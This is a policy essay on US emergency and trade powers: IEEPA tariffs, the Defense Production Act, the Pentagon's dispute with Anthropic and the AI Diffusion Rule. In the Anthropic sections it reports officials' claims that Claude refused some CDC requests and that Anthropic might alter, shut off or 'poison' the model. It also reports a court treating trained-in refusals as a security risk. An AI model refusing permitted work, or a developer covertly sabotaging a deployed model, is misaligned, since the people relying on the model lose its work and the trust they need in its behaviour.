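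Trump also used tariffs to press governments on matters outside trade. In July 2025 he declared an emergency over Brazil, partly because its courts were trying his ally Jair Bolsonaro, the former president. In August he imposed a tariff on India for buying Russian oil, and he lowered it in February 2026 after what the administration described as an Indian commitment to stop. The tariff on India was an unusual tool, but pressuring Russia over Ukraine was an ordinary purpose for IEEPA. The trade deficit is much harder to fit into the statute, because the United States had run one for decades and calling it "unusual and extraordinary" stretched the meaning of those words.

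### The Supreme Court's ruling

Small businesses and twelve states sued. On February 20, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that tariffs are taxes on imports, and the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. The government had conceded that presidents have no inherent power to impose tariffs in peacetime. Its case therefore depended on the words "regulate" and "importation" in IEEPA, which Roberts wrote "cannot bear such weight."

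IEEPA lists nine things a president may do with foreign transactions, and charging a duty is not one of them. When Congress lets presidents set tariffs, it uses words like "duty" and adds caps, time limits or a required investigation. The government could not name any statute in which the power to regulate includes the power to tax. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, may regulate securities trading but not tax it. IEEPA also lets presidents regulate exports, which the Constitution forbids taxing, so the government's reading would have made part of the statute unconstitutional.

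The six justices in the majority disagreed about the major questions doctrine, under which a president who claims an extraordinary power must point to clear authorization from Congress. Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett relied on it in addition to the statute's text. They refused to exempt emergency statutes, and quoted a 1952 warning by Justice Robert Jackson that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. The split limits the ruling's value as a precedent. In dissent, Brett Kavanaugh counted six justices who would apparently not apply the doctrine to foreign affairs, so someone challenging a different use of a security statute cannot rely on the doctrine.

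Kavanaugh, joined by Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, argued that tariffs, like quotas and embargoes, are a traditional way to regulate imports. In 1976, a year before IEEPA was enacted, the Court had unanimously let President Ford charge fees on imported oil under a law that authorized him to adjust imports but did not mention fees. Kavanaugh also found it odd that the ruling bars a president from charging even one dollar on imports from China, when everyone agreed that IEEPA lets a president block them all.

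Roberts answered that a tariff differs in kind from an embargo because it raises revenue. This only partly solves Kavanaugh's puzzle about the word "regulate", but the distinction helps explain mission creep. An embargo costs the country that imposes it, so its government has some reason to end it, whereas a tariff brings in money. The government told the Court that the tariffs would cut the national deficit by $4 trillion and that trade deals reached in reliance on them could be worth $15 trillion, which gave it reasons to keep the emergency going.

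The justices did not decide whether drugs or the trade deficit were genuine emergencies, and the government argued that no court could review that question. The ruling therefore limits what a president may do after declaring an emergency, but not the power to declare one. Trump ended the IEEPA tariffs on the day of the ruling. A month later he renewed the trade deficit emergency for another year.

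### What the administration used instead

Kavanaugh had predicted that the ruling might not constrain presidents much, because Trump had in effect "checked the wrong statutory box" and other laws might justify most of the same tariffs with a few more procedural steps. One of those laws was Section 232 of a 1962 trade act, which the administration has also applied to AI chips.

The administration turned first to Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974 for a 10 percent tariff on imports from around the world. Wiseman (2026) explains in *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall* that Section 122 allows tariffs for only 150 days, which ran out on July 24, and that Congress was unlikely to extend them before the midterm elections. Officials were therefore preparing longer-lasting tariffs under Section 301 of the same act, which covers unfair trade practices. In July Trump announced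 a 25 percent tariff on some Brazilian goods under that section, citing Brazil's trade practices. A year earlier he had cited Bolsonaro's trial. The complaint about trade may have merit, but giving a new reason for a tariff on the same country after a court struck down the earlier tariff invites suspicion of pretext. In November, Unruh (2026) reported a further set of tariffs in *Trump confirms new tariff schedule authorized by 1974 law*.

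The ruling still had a large effect. By mid-July the government had refunded $81 billion to importers, according to China Daily's *US government refunds $81b in illegal tariffs* (2026), although the customs agency later delayed the next phase of refunds. Monthly tariff revenue fell from a peak of $31.4 billion in October 2025 to $22 billion in March and April 2026. The replacement laws also require steps that IEEPA did not, such as investigating, consulting and publishing findings. The Regulatory Review's *Trade Regulation by Emergency* (2026) argues that such domestic rules now matter more because international trade law no longer reliably restrains unilateral tariffs. A president can still impose similar tariffs under these laws, but more slowly and with a written record that a court can examine.

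### Britain's freeze on Landsbanki

Britain had a similar argument in 2008 over a law with "anti-terrorism" in its title. Landsbanki, one of Iceland's largest banks, had taken deposits from British savers through its online brand Icesave and from many local councils through a British subsidiary. Iceland's government took over the failing bank on October 7. The next day, the British Treasury used this law to make *The Landsbanki Freezing Order 2008* at 10:00 a.m. The order took effect ten minutes later, and Parliament received it at noon. Press estimates of the frozen assets ranged from just under $4 billion to £4 billion. The freeze also covered the Icelandic government's and authorities' funds connected with the bank.

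The power came from the *Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001*, which Parliament passed three months after the September 11 attacks. Section 4 lets the Treasury freeze funds if it reasonably believes that a foreign government or a resident of a foreign country has taken, or is likely to take, "action to the detriment of the United Kingdom's economy (or part of it)". The section also allows a freeze over a threat to the life or property of British nationals or residents, but the Treasury cited only the economic ground.

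Defenders of the order argued that the act had never been limited to terrorism. A contributor to Lib Dem Voice, a website for supporters of the Liberal Democrats, pointed out that the section belongs to a part of the act called "freezing orders", which does not mention terrorism. This is convincing as a legal argument, because Parliament had given the Treasury a general economic power and the Treasury used it for an economic purpose. But Parliament had put that power in a bill about terrorism, at a time when few members wanted to be seen obstructing one. The same website carried a suggestion that the government move the power into a Finance Act, which would at least have labelled it accurately.

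Icelanders paid more attention to the law's anti-terrorism label than to the section used for the freeze. More than 80,000 people, in a country of about 320,000, signed a petition protesting that they were not terrorists. According to *Iceland bank freeze 'used anti-terror laws'*, a report from the time, relations between the two countries might sink to their lowest point in over thirty years. Iceland's prime minister, disappointed at how little help had come from the West, said he would look for "new friends" to lend his country money. Because he was complaining about the lack of help, his remark is not good evidence of how the freeze itself affected the alliance.

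Both Houses of Parliament approved the order on October 28, as the act required, and the Treasury revoked it in 2009, within about a year of the freeze. The British power was about as broad as IEEPA, but a freezing order needs Parliament's approval to continue, whereas an American emergency continues unless Congress can stop it. The difference is limited in practice because a British government normally controls the House of Commons, and the vote came twenty days after the money was frozen. Ministers still had to defend the order in public within the month.

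### The case for open-ended powers

IEEPA's uses widened because several weaknesses reinforced one another. Its broad wording gave presidents a plausible argument for each new use. Courts mostly deferred to presidents on foreign affairs, and once a use had gone unchallenged for years, as with the settlement of claims against Iran, they treated that history as a reason to allow it. A president could renew an emergency with a signature, but Congress needed a majority large enough to override a veto to end one, so a use that most members opposed could continue indefinitely.

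Defenders of flexible powers reply that nobody can list emergencies in advance. In an earlier case about student debt, government lawyers argued that emergency statutes exist to let officials respond to "unforeseen emergencies", and they made nearly the same argument for IEEPA. They have a point, because Congress in 1977 could not have named ransomware gangs or AI models in a statute, and a hostile government would move its money while a president waited for a new law to freeze it. Kavanaugh added that Congress writes foreign affairs laws broadly on purpose, and that it can take power back by amending them or by refusing to fund what a president wants.

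But amending a law over a president's objection takes the same two-thirds majority, and refusing funds works best against policies that cost money, whereas asset freezes cost the Treasury little and tariffs raise revenue. The argument from unforeseen events is also much stronger in the first weeks of an emergency than in its tenth year, because by then Congress has had ample time to legislate.

Casey and colleagues discuss one reform under which a president could still act at once, but the emergency would end unless Congress passed a resolution approving it. If that applied to every renewal, Congress would now face about fifty votes a year, and members might come to approve renewals as routinely as presidents now issue them. Requiring approval only for new emergencies would avoid this, but it would leave the old ones in place, including the Iranian emergency of 1979.

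## The Defense Production Act, from safety reporting to a threat against Anthropic

The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) also gives presidents broad economic powers, most of which they can use without declaring an emergency. Congress passed it during the Korean War, when the government needed to steer scarce metals to arms factories. In 2023 President Biden relied on it to make AI companies report on the safety of their largest models. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare.

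### How the DPA came to cover AI

The DPA's powers serve "the national defense", a term Congress has widened over the decades. Charlie Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, recounts that presidents at first used the act only for defense production. Congress later added energy, space, homeland security and critical infrastructure to the definition, which now also covers "any directly related activity". Presidents of both parties have used this breadth, invoking the DPA to get natural gas to California during the energy crisis of 2000–2001 and to stop Chinese companies from buying into American semiconductor firms.

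Section 705 lets the president demand reports and records, inspect property and take sworn testimony as may be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer the act. It expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. BIS, which exercises this power for the president, had mostly used it for one-off surveys of particular industries, including one of AI in 1994. Agencies such as the Defense Department and NASA request these surveys, which commonly cover staff, suppliers, finances, research and competitive outlook.

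The power had critics before anyone used it on large AI models. After signing a renewal of the act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush complained that collecting such data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans" who own and work in businesses. In 2021 James Baker, a former military appeals judge, called the authority in section 705 strong and clearly written, but predicted "challenge and controversy" if the government applied it to AI research.

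### The reporting scheme under Executive Order 14110

Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to collect information on "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. BIS began with a mandatory survey of selected companies on January 26, 2024. That September it proposed a permanent scheme in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). A company would have to notify BIS if, within six months, it planned to do either of these things:

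- train a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP
- build or acquire a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of more than 10²⁰ operations per second and very fast links between its machines

BIS estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded these thresholds. It planned a separate survey, with a lower threshold of 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

Companies would notify BIS every quarter. BIS would then send questions, which a company would have to answer within 30 days. If BIS asked for clarification, the company would have seven days to respond. A company that stopped all such work would still have to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters.

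The questions had to cover how the company protected its training runs and model weights, and who owned and held the weights. They also had to cover the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities. But BIS wrote that its questions "may not be limited to" the listed topics, so it could have asked about matters well beyond safety without changing the rule.

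A cluster at the threshold that runs at 40 percent of its theoretical maximum speed could complete about six training runs of threshold size in the six months that a notice covers. Chips do not reach their maximum speed during training, partly because they have to wait for data from one another. At 40 percent, the cluster performs 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

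An official can learn a good deal about a company's strategy from its plans for the next six months. Suppose a company's April notice and its answers to BIS describe a new threshold-size cluster in Ohio and a single training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that will start there on July 1. At 40 percent utilization the run will take about 145 days, so the official can expect it to end in late November and a new model to follow some time later. The official can also estimate how much the company has spent on chips, and can see where it will need electricity and that it has chosen to train one large model instead of several smaller ones. Answers about the weights would show which partners hold copies. If the next notice lists no new run, the company may be short of money or chips, or may have found a method that needs less training. BIS would have the same information about each competitor, and it also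 decides on export licenses for AI chips.

BIS was open about its industrial aims. It wanted to know whether the government should stimulate the development of these models or act "to support the development of specific types of models". It also planned to use the answers in policy decisions about the "international competitiveness of the industrial base". BIS gave safety reasons too, saying that unreliable models could cause fatal accidents in military equipment and that adversaries could steal models or use them to develop weapons.

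Because section 705 covers information that serves the national defense, BIS had to present a safety scheme partly as a study of industry. Using the answers to decide which developers to subsidize would have fit the stated purpose, even though the title of Biden's order promised "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. Critics thought the safety scheme itself misused the act. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, argued that the DPA was an emergency law that the government should not use in normal times for purposes unrelated to defense production.

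### OpenAI's request and Bullock's defense of the rule

None of the leading AI companies that commented on the proposal objected to mandatory reporting itself. Anthropic asked BIS to require reports twice a year instead of every quarter, allow more time for answers, and store them securely. OpenAI went further, asking BIS to collect only standardized information relevant to national security and to use it for the "sole purpose" of making sure that safe, reliable and effective AI remained available.

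Bullock thought the rule was lawful without any such limit. The act defines national defense very broadly, nothing in it prevents BIS from running a survey indefinitely, and presidents had used it for civilian purposes for decades. He thought critics could reasonably call the scheme bad policy but had a much harder time showing that it was illegal. He also pointed out that, as AI advanced, BIS might change both the information it requested and the purposes for which it used that information.

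If Bullock was right, OpenAI had good reason to ask for a limit, because the law would not have set one. The act makes survey answers confidential, but a rule against disclosing information does not necessarily stop officials from using it for a new purpose. A flexible scheme lets a safety regulator ask about dangers that nobody foresaw when it wrote the rule, but it gives the same freedom to officials who are no longer pursuing safety.

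President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule. This removed the instruction that the rule was meant to carry out, and the quarterly reports never began. The revocation did not change section 705, so a later president could order similar reports as long as Congress keeps renewing the DPA.

### The ultimatum of February 2026

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's contract terms allowed the military to use Claude for analyzing foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. According to the undisputed facts in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could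 not see what the military asked Claude to do and could not alter or switch off a model after delivering it.

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Hegseth required similar wording in all of the department's AI contracts. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

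Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but he gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk and stop working with it. Or the Pentagon might use the DPA to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

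### What the DPA could have compelled

Biden had used Title VII of the DPA, which contains section 705, to ask companies questions. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) judged that Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I, which lets a president give companies orders. The government routinely uses Title I to move its purchases to the front of a supplier's queue. Under Title I, a president can also force a company to accept a contract, and can allocate goods and services "upon such conditions" as the president thinks necessary. Officials rationed copper and aluminum this way during the Korean War and redirected medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. Officials have used these broader powers so rarely that courts have hardly tested them.

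The strength of the threat depended on what the Pentagon wanted. If it wanted the existing model without the contractual limits, it could argue that it was buying the same product on different terms. Anthropic could answer that the limits were part of what it sold, and that it offered nobody Claude without them. Rozenshtein thought the Act's wording on allocation arguably favored the government, and quoted Bullock's view that neither argument was "a slam dunk".

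The government would have had a weaker case for forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove safeguards from the model itself. A retrained model looks like a new product, and the act does not clearly let a president demand something a company does not make. Rozenshtein compares such a demand to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software for unlocking iPhones. A judge refused one of those requests, but the FBI was relying on a much weaker statute. Forced retraining would also raise the question of whether training a model is a form of speech, as Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit did about source code in the 1990s.

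Hegseth's threat could work even if he was wrong about the law, as long as Anthropic found it credible enough to give in. Other leading AI companies had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms, at least for unclassified work. A company that wanted to challenge a DPA order would probably have had to obey it first and then ask a court for relief, because refusing to comply is a crime.

The reporting scheme and the threat both relied on the DPA. One administration used it to learn about developers' safeguards, and the next threatened to use it to override a developer's safeguards. If Hegseth had carried out the threat, he would have reused the legal authority behind the reporting scheme, but not the data it collected. There is no public evidence that officials misused anything AI companies told BIS in the 2024 survey.

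As Rozenshtein notes, Biden's order made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the DPA does not apply to AI at all. This effect was probably small, since the act is broad enough that a government lawyer could have argued that it covers AI without that precedent. Although Republicans had called Biden's reporting requirements overreach, a Republican administration then threatened to use the act far more coercively.

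### Two laws about sabotage

On February 26 Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and called the firm an "out-of-control, Radical Left AI company". Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, but did not invoke the DPA. He also banned every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, the ban meant that a company selling boots to the army could not use Claude to answer customers' emails.

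The Pentagon based the designation on two laws about the sabotage of government computer systems. According to an article in Lawfare, Congress passed the older one, section 3252 of Title 10, after a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to get into classified Pentagon networks. The section lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems to reduce the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert them. Pentagon instructions from 2012 gave foreign intelligence services and terrorists as examples of adversaries.

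The newer law, section 4713 of Title 41, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Its definition of a supply chain risk is similar but broader, because the threat can come from "any person", not only an adversary, and the person need only "otherwise manipulate" a product in a way that affects how it works. Companies can challenge an exclusion under section 4713 only in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore went to two courts on March 9, and they reached opposite conclusions.

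### Judge Lin's finding on motive

Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California heard the section 3252 case and Anthropic's challenges to Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. She suspended all three measures on March 26, and on August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for criticizing them, and had given it no chance to respond before they acted. She also held that section 3252 covers covert acts, and that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on a contract term.

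Her finding on motive relied heavily on what officials had written. When Hegseth announced the measures, he accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance". The only written rationale was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei. Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". He dated the memo March 2, one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the designation it was supposed to justify.

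Other evidence suggested that officials did not regard Anthropic as a saboteur. On March 4, the day after Hegseth finalized the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model that can be used for cybersecurity. Lin also cited the DPA threat, in which Hegseth proposed to declare Anthropic essential to national security three days before he declared it a danger.

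The government's technical argument changed during the case. On March 17 Michael warned in a declaration that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during a military operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk from updates, and government lawyers then argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Lin answered that many software suppliers could put something harmful in an update, and that the Pentagon tests each Claude model before using it. She concluded that the official reasons appeared to be a pretext.

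The Pentagon had also skipped steps that Congress requires under section 3252. The secretary must explain to congressional committees which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent the committees identical letters that discussed no alternatives. The most obvious alternative was to stop buying Claude, and Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to do so. She ruled against Anthropic on its claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers.

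These measures also threatened AI safety work outside Anthropic. In a court brief, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that punishing Anthropic would discourage experts from openly discussing how AI could cause a catastrophe. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about the consequences of working with it, and the company estimated that it could lose several billion dollars in 2026 revenue if the measures stood.

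### The government's case and the D.C. Circuit

The government told Lin that the case was about a contract, not speech. It argued that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms silently. In a post that appears in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that the military needs full access to any model it builds into sensitive systems, and that control over operations belongs to the president and the Pentagon.

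Officials cited three incidents to explain why they had lost trust in Anthropic:

- In December 2025, according to Michael, Anthropic's leaders offered exceptions to a restriction if the Pentagon called them for permission in real time. Michael took this as a claim to approve military decisions.
- In 2025 Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).
- An Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation.

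The first incident is the government's best argument, because no commander would want to phone a supplier during a battle. The other two are weaker. The CDC had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Before Hegseth acted, Amodei had confirmed to the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the operation.

The D.C. Circuit was more receptive to the government. On April 8 it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case, but it agreed to hear the case quickly. In an order quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict".

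On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Writing for the majority, Judge Gregory Katsas pointed out that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. A recent disagreement over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform as intended. Katsas found that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and given it a fair chance to contest the exclusion. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

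The disagreement with Lin comes partly from the wording of the two statutes, since Anthropic more easily counts as "any person" than as "an adversary". But the courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. Katsas concluded that it had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting more regulation of AI. Lin instead considered Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon during the negotiations, which Michael's memo gives as a reason. Just Security sensibly argues that courts have strong reasons to defer if the Pentagon decides that Claude is unsuitable for sensitive military work, but that they should not give the same deference to a designation that punishes a company for its advocacy.

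The majority's reasoning could affect every developer that trains its models to refuse certain requests. Katsas treated restrictions that Anthropic had disclosed as evidence that it might manipulate a government system. If he is right, the Pentagon can treat a developer's safety training as a security risk even when the developer has hidden nothing. Anthropic has no right to a military contract, and soldiers need software that does what they expect. But the Pentagon can meet that need by buying a different model, without using a law about sabotage.

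Others have criticized the ruling for similar reasons. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Kevin Frazier (2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its decision, although Congress's words show that it had different threats in mind. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology industry association CCIA, warns that the ruling widens the concept of a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of what it covers.

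On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. In late November the court had not yet decided whether to rehear the case. Samuel Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take it, because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal of Lin's March injunction was on hold while both sides waited for the D.C. Circuit.

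For now, each side has won part of the dispute. Lin's ruling blocks Trump's order to federal agencies, Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic, and the designation under section 3252. Under section 4713, the Pentagon may still keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it.

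## Controls on model weights and the use of chip licenses to steer investment

Export rules decide which foreigners may use American chips and models. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It contained what National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025) calls the first export controls on AI models, and it capped the number of advanced chips that most countries could buy. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and instead negotiated with one government at a time. Foreign investment in the United States became one of the conditions for getting chips.

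### The control on closed weights

The rule added model weights, under the number 4E091, to the list of items that need an export license. According to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), the control initially covered models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP or more, the same as the reporting threshold in Biden's Executive Order 14110.

The control applied only to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, so anyone could still publish weights. BIS also exempted closed models less capable than the best open one, even if their training had passed the threshold, because withholding a model achieves little when a foreign buyer can download an equally good one. The effective threshold would have risen each time somebody released a stronger open model.

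Exporting model weights to any destination required a license, but companies from the United States and 18 allies could use an exception. It let them send weights to their own facilities, if these were secure enough, almost anywhere outside the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. BIS would normally refuse licenses for companies from other countries. The control also covered fine-tuned versions of controlled models and weights produced abroad with American chips.

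The rule was much looser for people working inside the United States. It waived deemed-export licenses for permanent employees of companies from the 19 countries, so a Chinese engineer on the permanent staff of an American developer could handle the weights without a license. American developers employ many foreign researchers and would have lost staff under a stricter rule. But the waiver left the developers to guard against theft by insiders.

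### What a secure data center had to have

BIS offered two kinds of advance approval to companies that wanted large numbers of chips. A company from the top group of 19 countries could apply for universal approval, which let it build data centers around the world. Companies from most other countries could apply for national approval, one country at a time. Both kinds of approval required companies to meet the security standards set out in the rule, which AGORA reproduces in *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025).

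The data center had to meet FedRAMP High, a demanding US government standard for cloud services, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. Server areas could not have windows. Guards had to patrol around the clock unless the site had an intrusion alarm that brought a response within 15 minutes. People who had worked for the government, intelligence services or armed forces of China or another embargoed country were not supposed to get unescorted access.

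Other requirements dealt with theft over a network. The operator had to keep controlled weights on machines that no other organization used, and to limit how fast data could leave through each connection. If the permitted rate would let someone copy the whole model within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, carefully reviewed interface. For a model with one terabyte of weights, this restriction applied to any connection faster than about 63 kilobytes per second, a rate slower than most home internet. The requirement is strict but makes sense, because a thief has to copy the weights only once.

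Applicants also had to report joint ventures and most Chinese investors, have a credible plan for respecting human rights, and show that they did not depend on advanced chips or networking equipment from Chinese companies. A company seeking national approval had to give BIS a list of its current and potential customers and update the list of current customers twice a year. BIS had a security reason to ask, because a customer might be buying computing power for a Chinese laboratory. But an American cloud company competing for the same customers would also value the list, and the conditions did not limit BIS to using it for security.

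### Two aims, and an example from Warsaw

Officials openly gave both security and economic reasons for the rule. The official notice, reproduced in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), opens by warning that advanced models could help people without expertise develop weapons of mass destruction, and support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. It also quotes ECRA's passage on American technological leadership. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) put the economic aim more bluntly: "it is essential that we do not offshore this critical technology". Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the rule would ensure that the infrastructure for training the most advanced models stayed in the United States and closely allied countries.

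The Biden administration was therefore not engaging in mission creep when it pursued both aims. But many of the conditions served both, so a foreign government could not easily tell whether Washington distrusted its security or wanted its investment.

In countries outside the top group, such as Poland, the rule allowed approved companies to store controlled model weights only in facilities that a company from the top group owned or operated. Suppose a Polish cloud company and a German one built identical data centers in Warsaw, both meeting every security standard. An American developer with universal approval that wanted to serve Polish customers with a model trained on 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP could store the weights in the German company's data center but not in the Polish company's.

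If the developer next wanted to train a larger model in Europe, it could not use either building in Warsaw, however secure, because training above the threshold had to take place within the top group of countries unless BIS made an exception. The German company would have to build a second data center in Germany. Data centers in Poland could still run finished models and fine-tune them with up to a quarter of the computing power used in the original training, but the training center and its jobs would be in Germany.

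A data center's location affects its security. A host government can send in police however well the site is protected, and Washington may find some governments easier to reason with than others. But this is a weak argument for leaving Poland out of the top group, since Poland is a NATO member that hosts thousands of American troops, and Ireland was included without being in NATO.

### Chip caps and the limits on building abroad

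The rule counted chips by "total processing performance", a measure based on a chip's speed and the length of the numbers it handles. The White House also gave the limits in graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. Its figures work out to about 15,800 units of performance per GPU. The main limits were as follows.

| Buyer | Limit |
|---|---|
| Company based and buying in the top group | None |
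| Any buyer with small orders, outside embargoed countries | About 1,700 GPUs a year without a license |
| All buyers without advance approval in any other country, together | 50,000 GPUs from 2025 to 2027, or 100,000 if their government signed an arrangement with Washington |
| Company with national approval, in each country | 40,000 GPUs in early 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027 |
| Company with universal approval | 7 percent of its computing power in any one country outside the top group, and 25 percent in all such countries |

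Small orders did not count toward a country's cap. BIS would normally approve other applications until the country reached its cap, and then refuse them. India, with more than 1.4 billion people, had the same cap as Malta, with about half a million.

American companies with universal approval also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. This requirement and the percentages in the table affected investment most directly. A company that wanted 70,000 GPUs in Malaysia needed a million worldwide, with at least 500,000 in the United States, or about seven for each one in Malaysia.

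A limit on each country has a plausible security purpose, since it restricts what any one government could seize. The requirement to keep half at home is much harder to justify on security grounds, because BIS already trusted the 18 allies enough to let their companies buy unlimited chips. An official might answer that the American government can protect a data center in Virginia more easily than one in Norway. Even so, the requirement did more to keep the industry in the United States than to prevent the theft of weights.

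The arrangements between governments had less to do with security. To double its country's chip cap, a government had to align its policies with those of the United States on export controls, technology security and clean energy. Clean energy policy does not prevent the theft of models. The Biden administration had therefore already planned to trade access to chips for other policies, though it said so publicly and offered the same terms to many governments.

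### Objections and the authors' defense

The top group included ten of the European Union's 27 members and left out Poland, Portugal, Austria and 14 others. On the day of the announcement, two members of the European Commission, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, objected to restrictions on some EU countries and argued that selling chips to the whole EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The division also complicated trade within the EU's single market. A company could sell a server made in Munich to a customer in Warsaw without a customs check, but it might now need permission from the US government if the server contained American chips.

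The industry mostly complained about losing customers. Nvidia called the rule misguided and said it would weaken American competitiveness. In February 2025 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, warned that countries in the middle group would look elsewhere for AI infrastructure, which would benefit China. Smith's objection deserves some weight because Microsoft was a strong candidate for universal approval, which would have given it an advantage over foreign cloud companies in those countries.

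Officials replied that few buyers would notice the limits. The White House said the overwhelming majority of orders, especially those from universities, hospitals and research organizations, were for fewer than 1,700 GPUs and would move faster under the rule. Officials had spent ten months consulting companies, allies and members of Congress from both parties. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the rule would protect the most advanced technology while sharing its benefits with partner countries.

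The defense was convincing for a hospital but less so for a government planning a national AI industry. The caps affected the large data centers such a government would want, and nobody outside the top group could be sure that Washington would raise them in 2028. But Smith's forecast assumed that Chinese companies would have enough good chips to sell. The caps never took effect, so neither side's prediction was tested.

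### Rescission by press release

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a summary by the law firm Jenner & Block, quotes BIS calling the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promising a much simpler replacement that would ensure American "AI dominance", but the replacement took 18 months.

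Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the Commerce Department could drop the Diffusion Rule without telling Congress. The GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (May 2026) found that the rule was still law, although the department was acting as if it were not. The department argued that its press release merely began the process of replacing the rule. The GAO accepted this for the planned rescission but not for the instruction to stop enforcing the rule, which immediately changed what companies had to do. That instruction was itself a rule, so the department should have submitted it to Congress, which would then have had a chance to overturn it.

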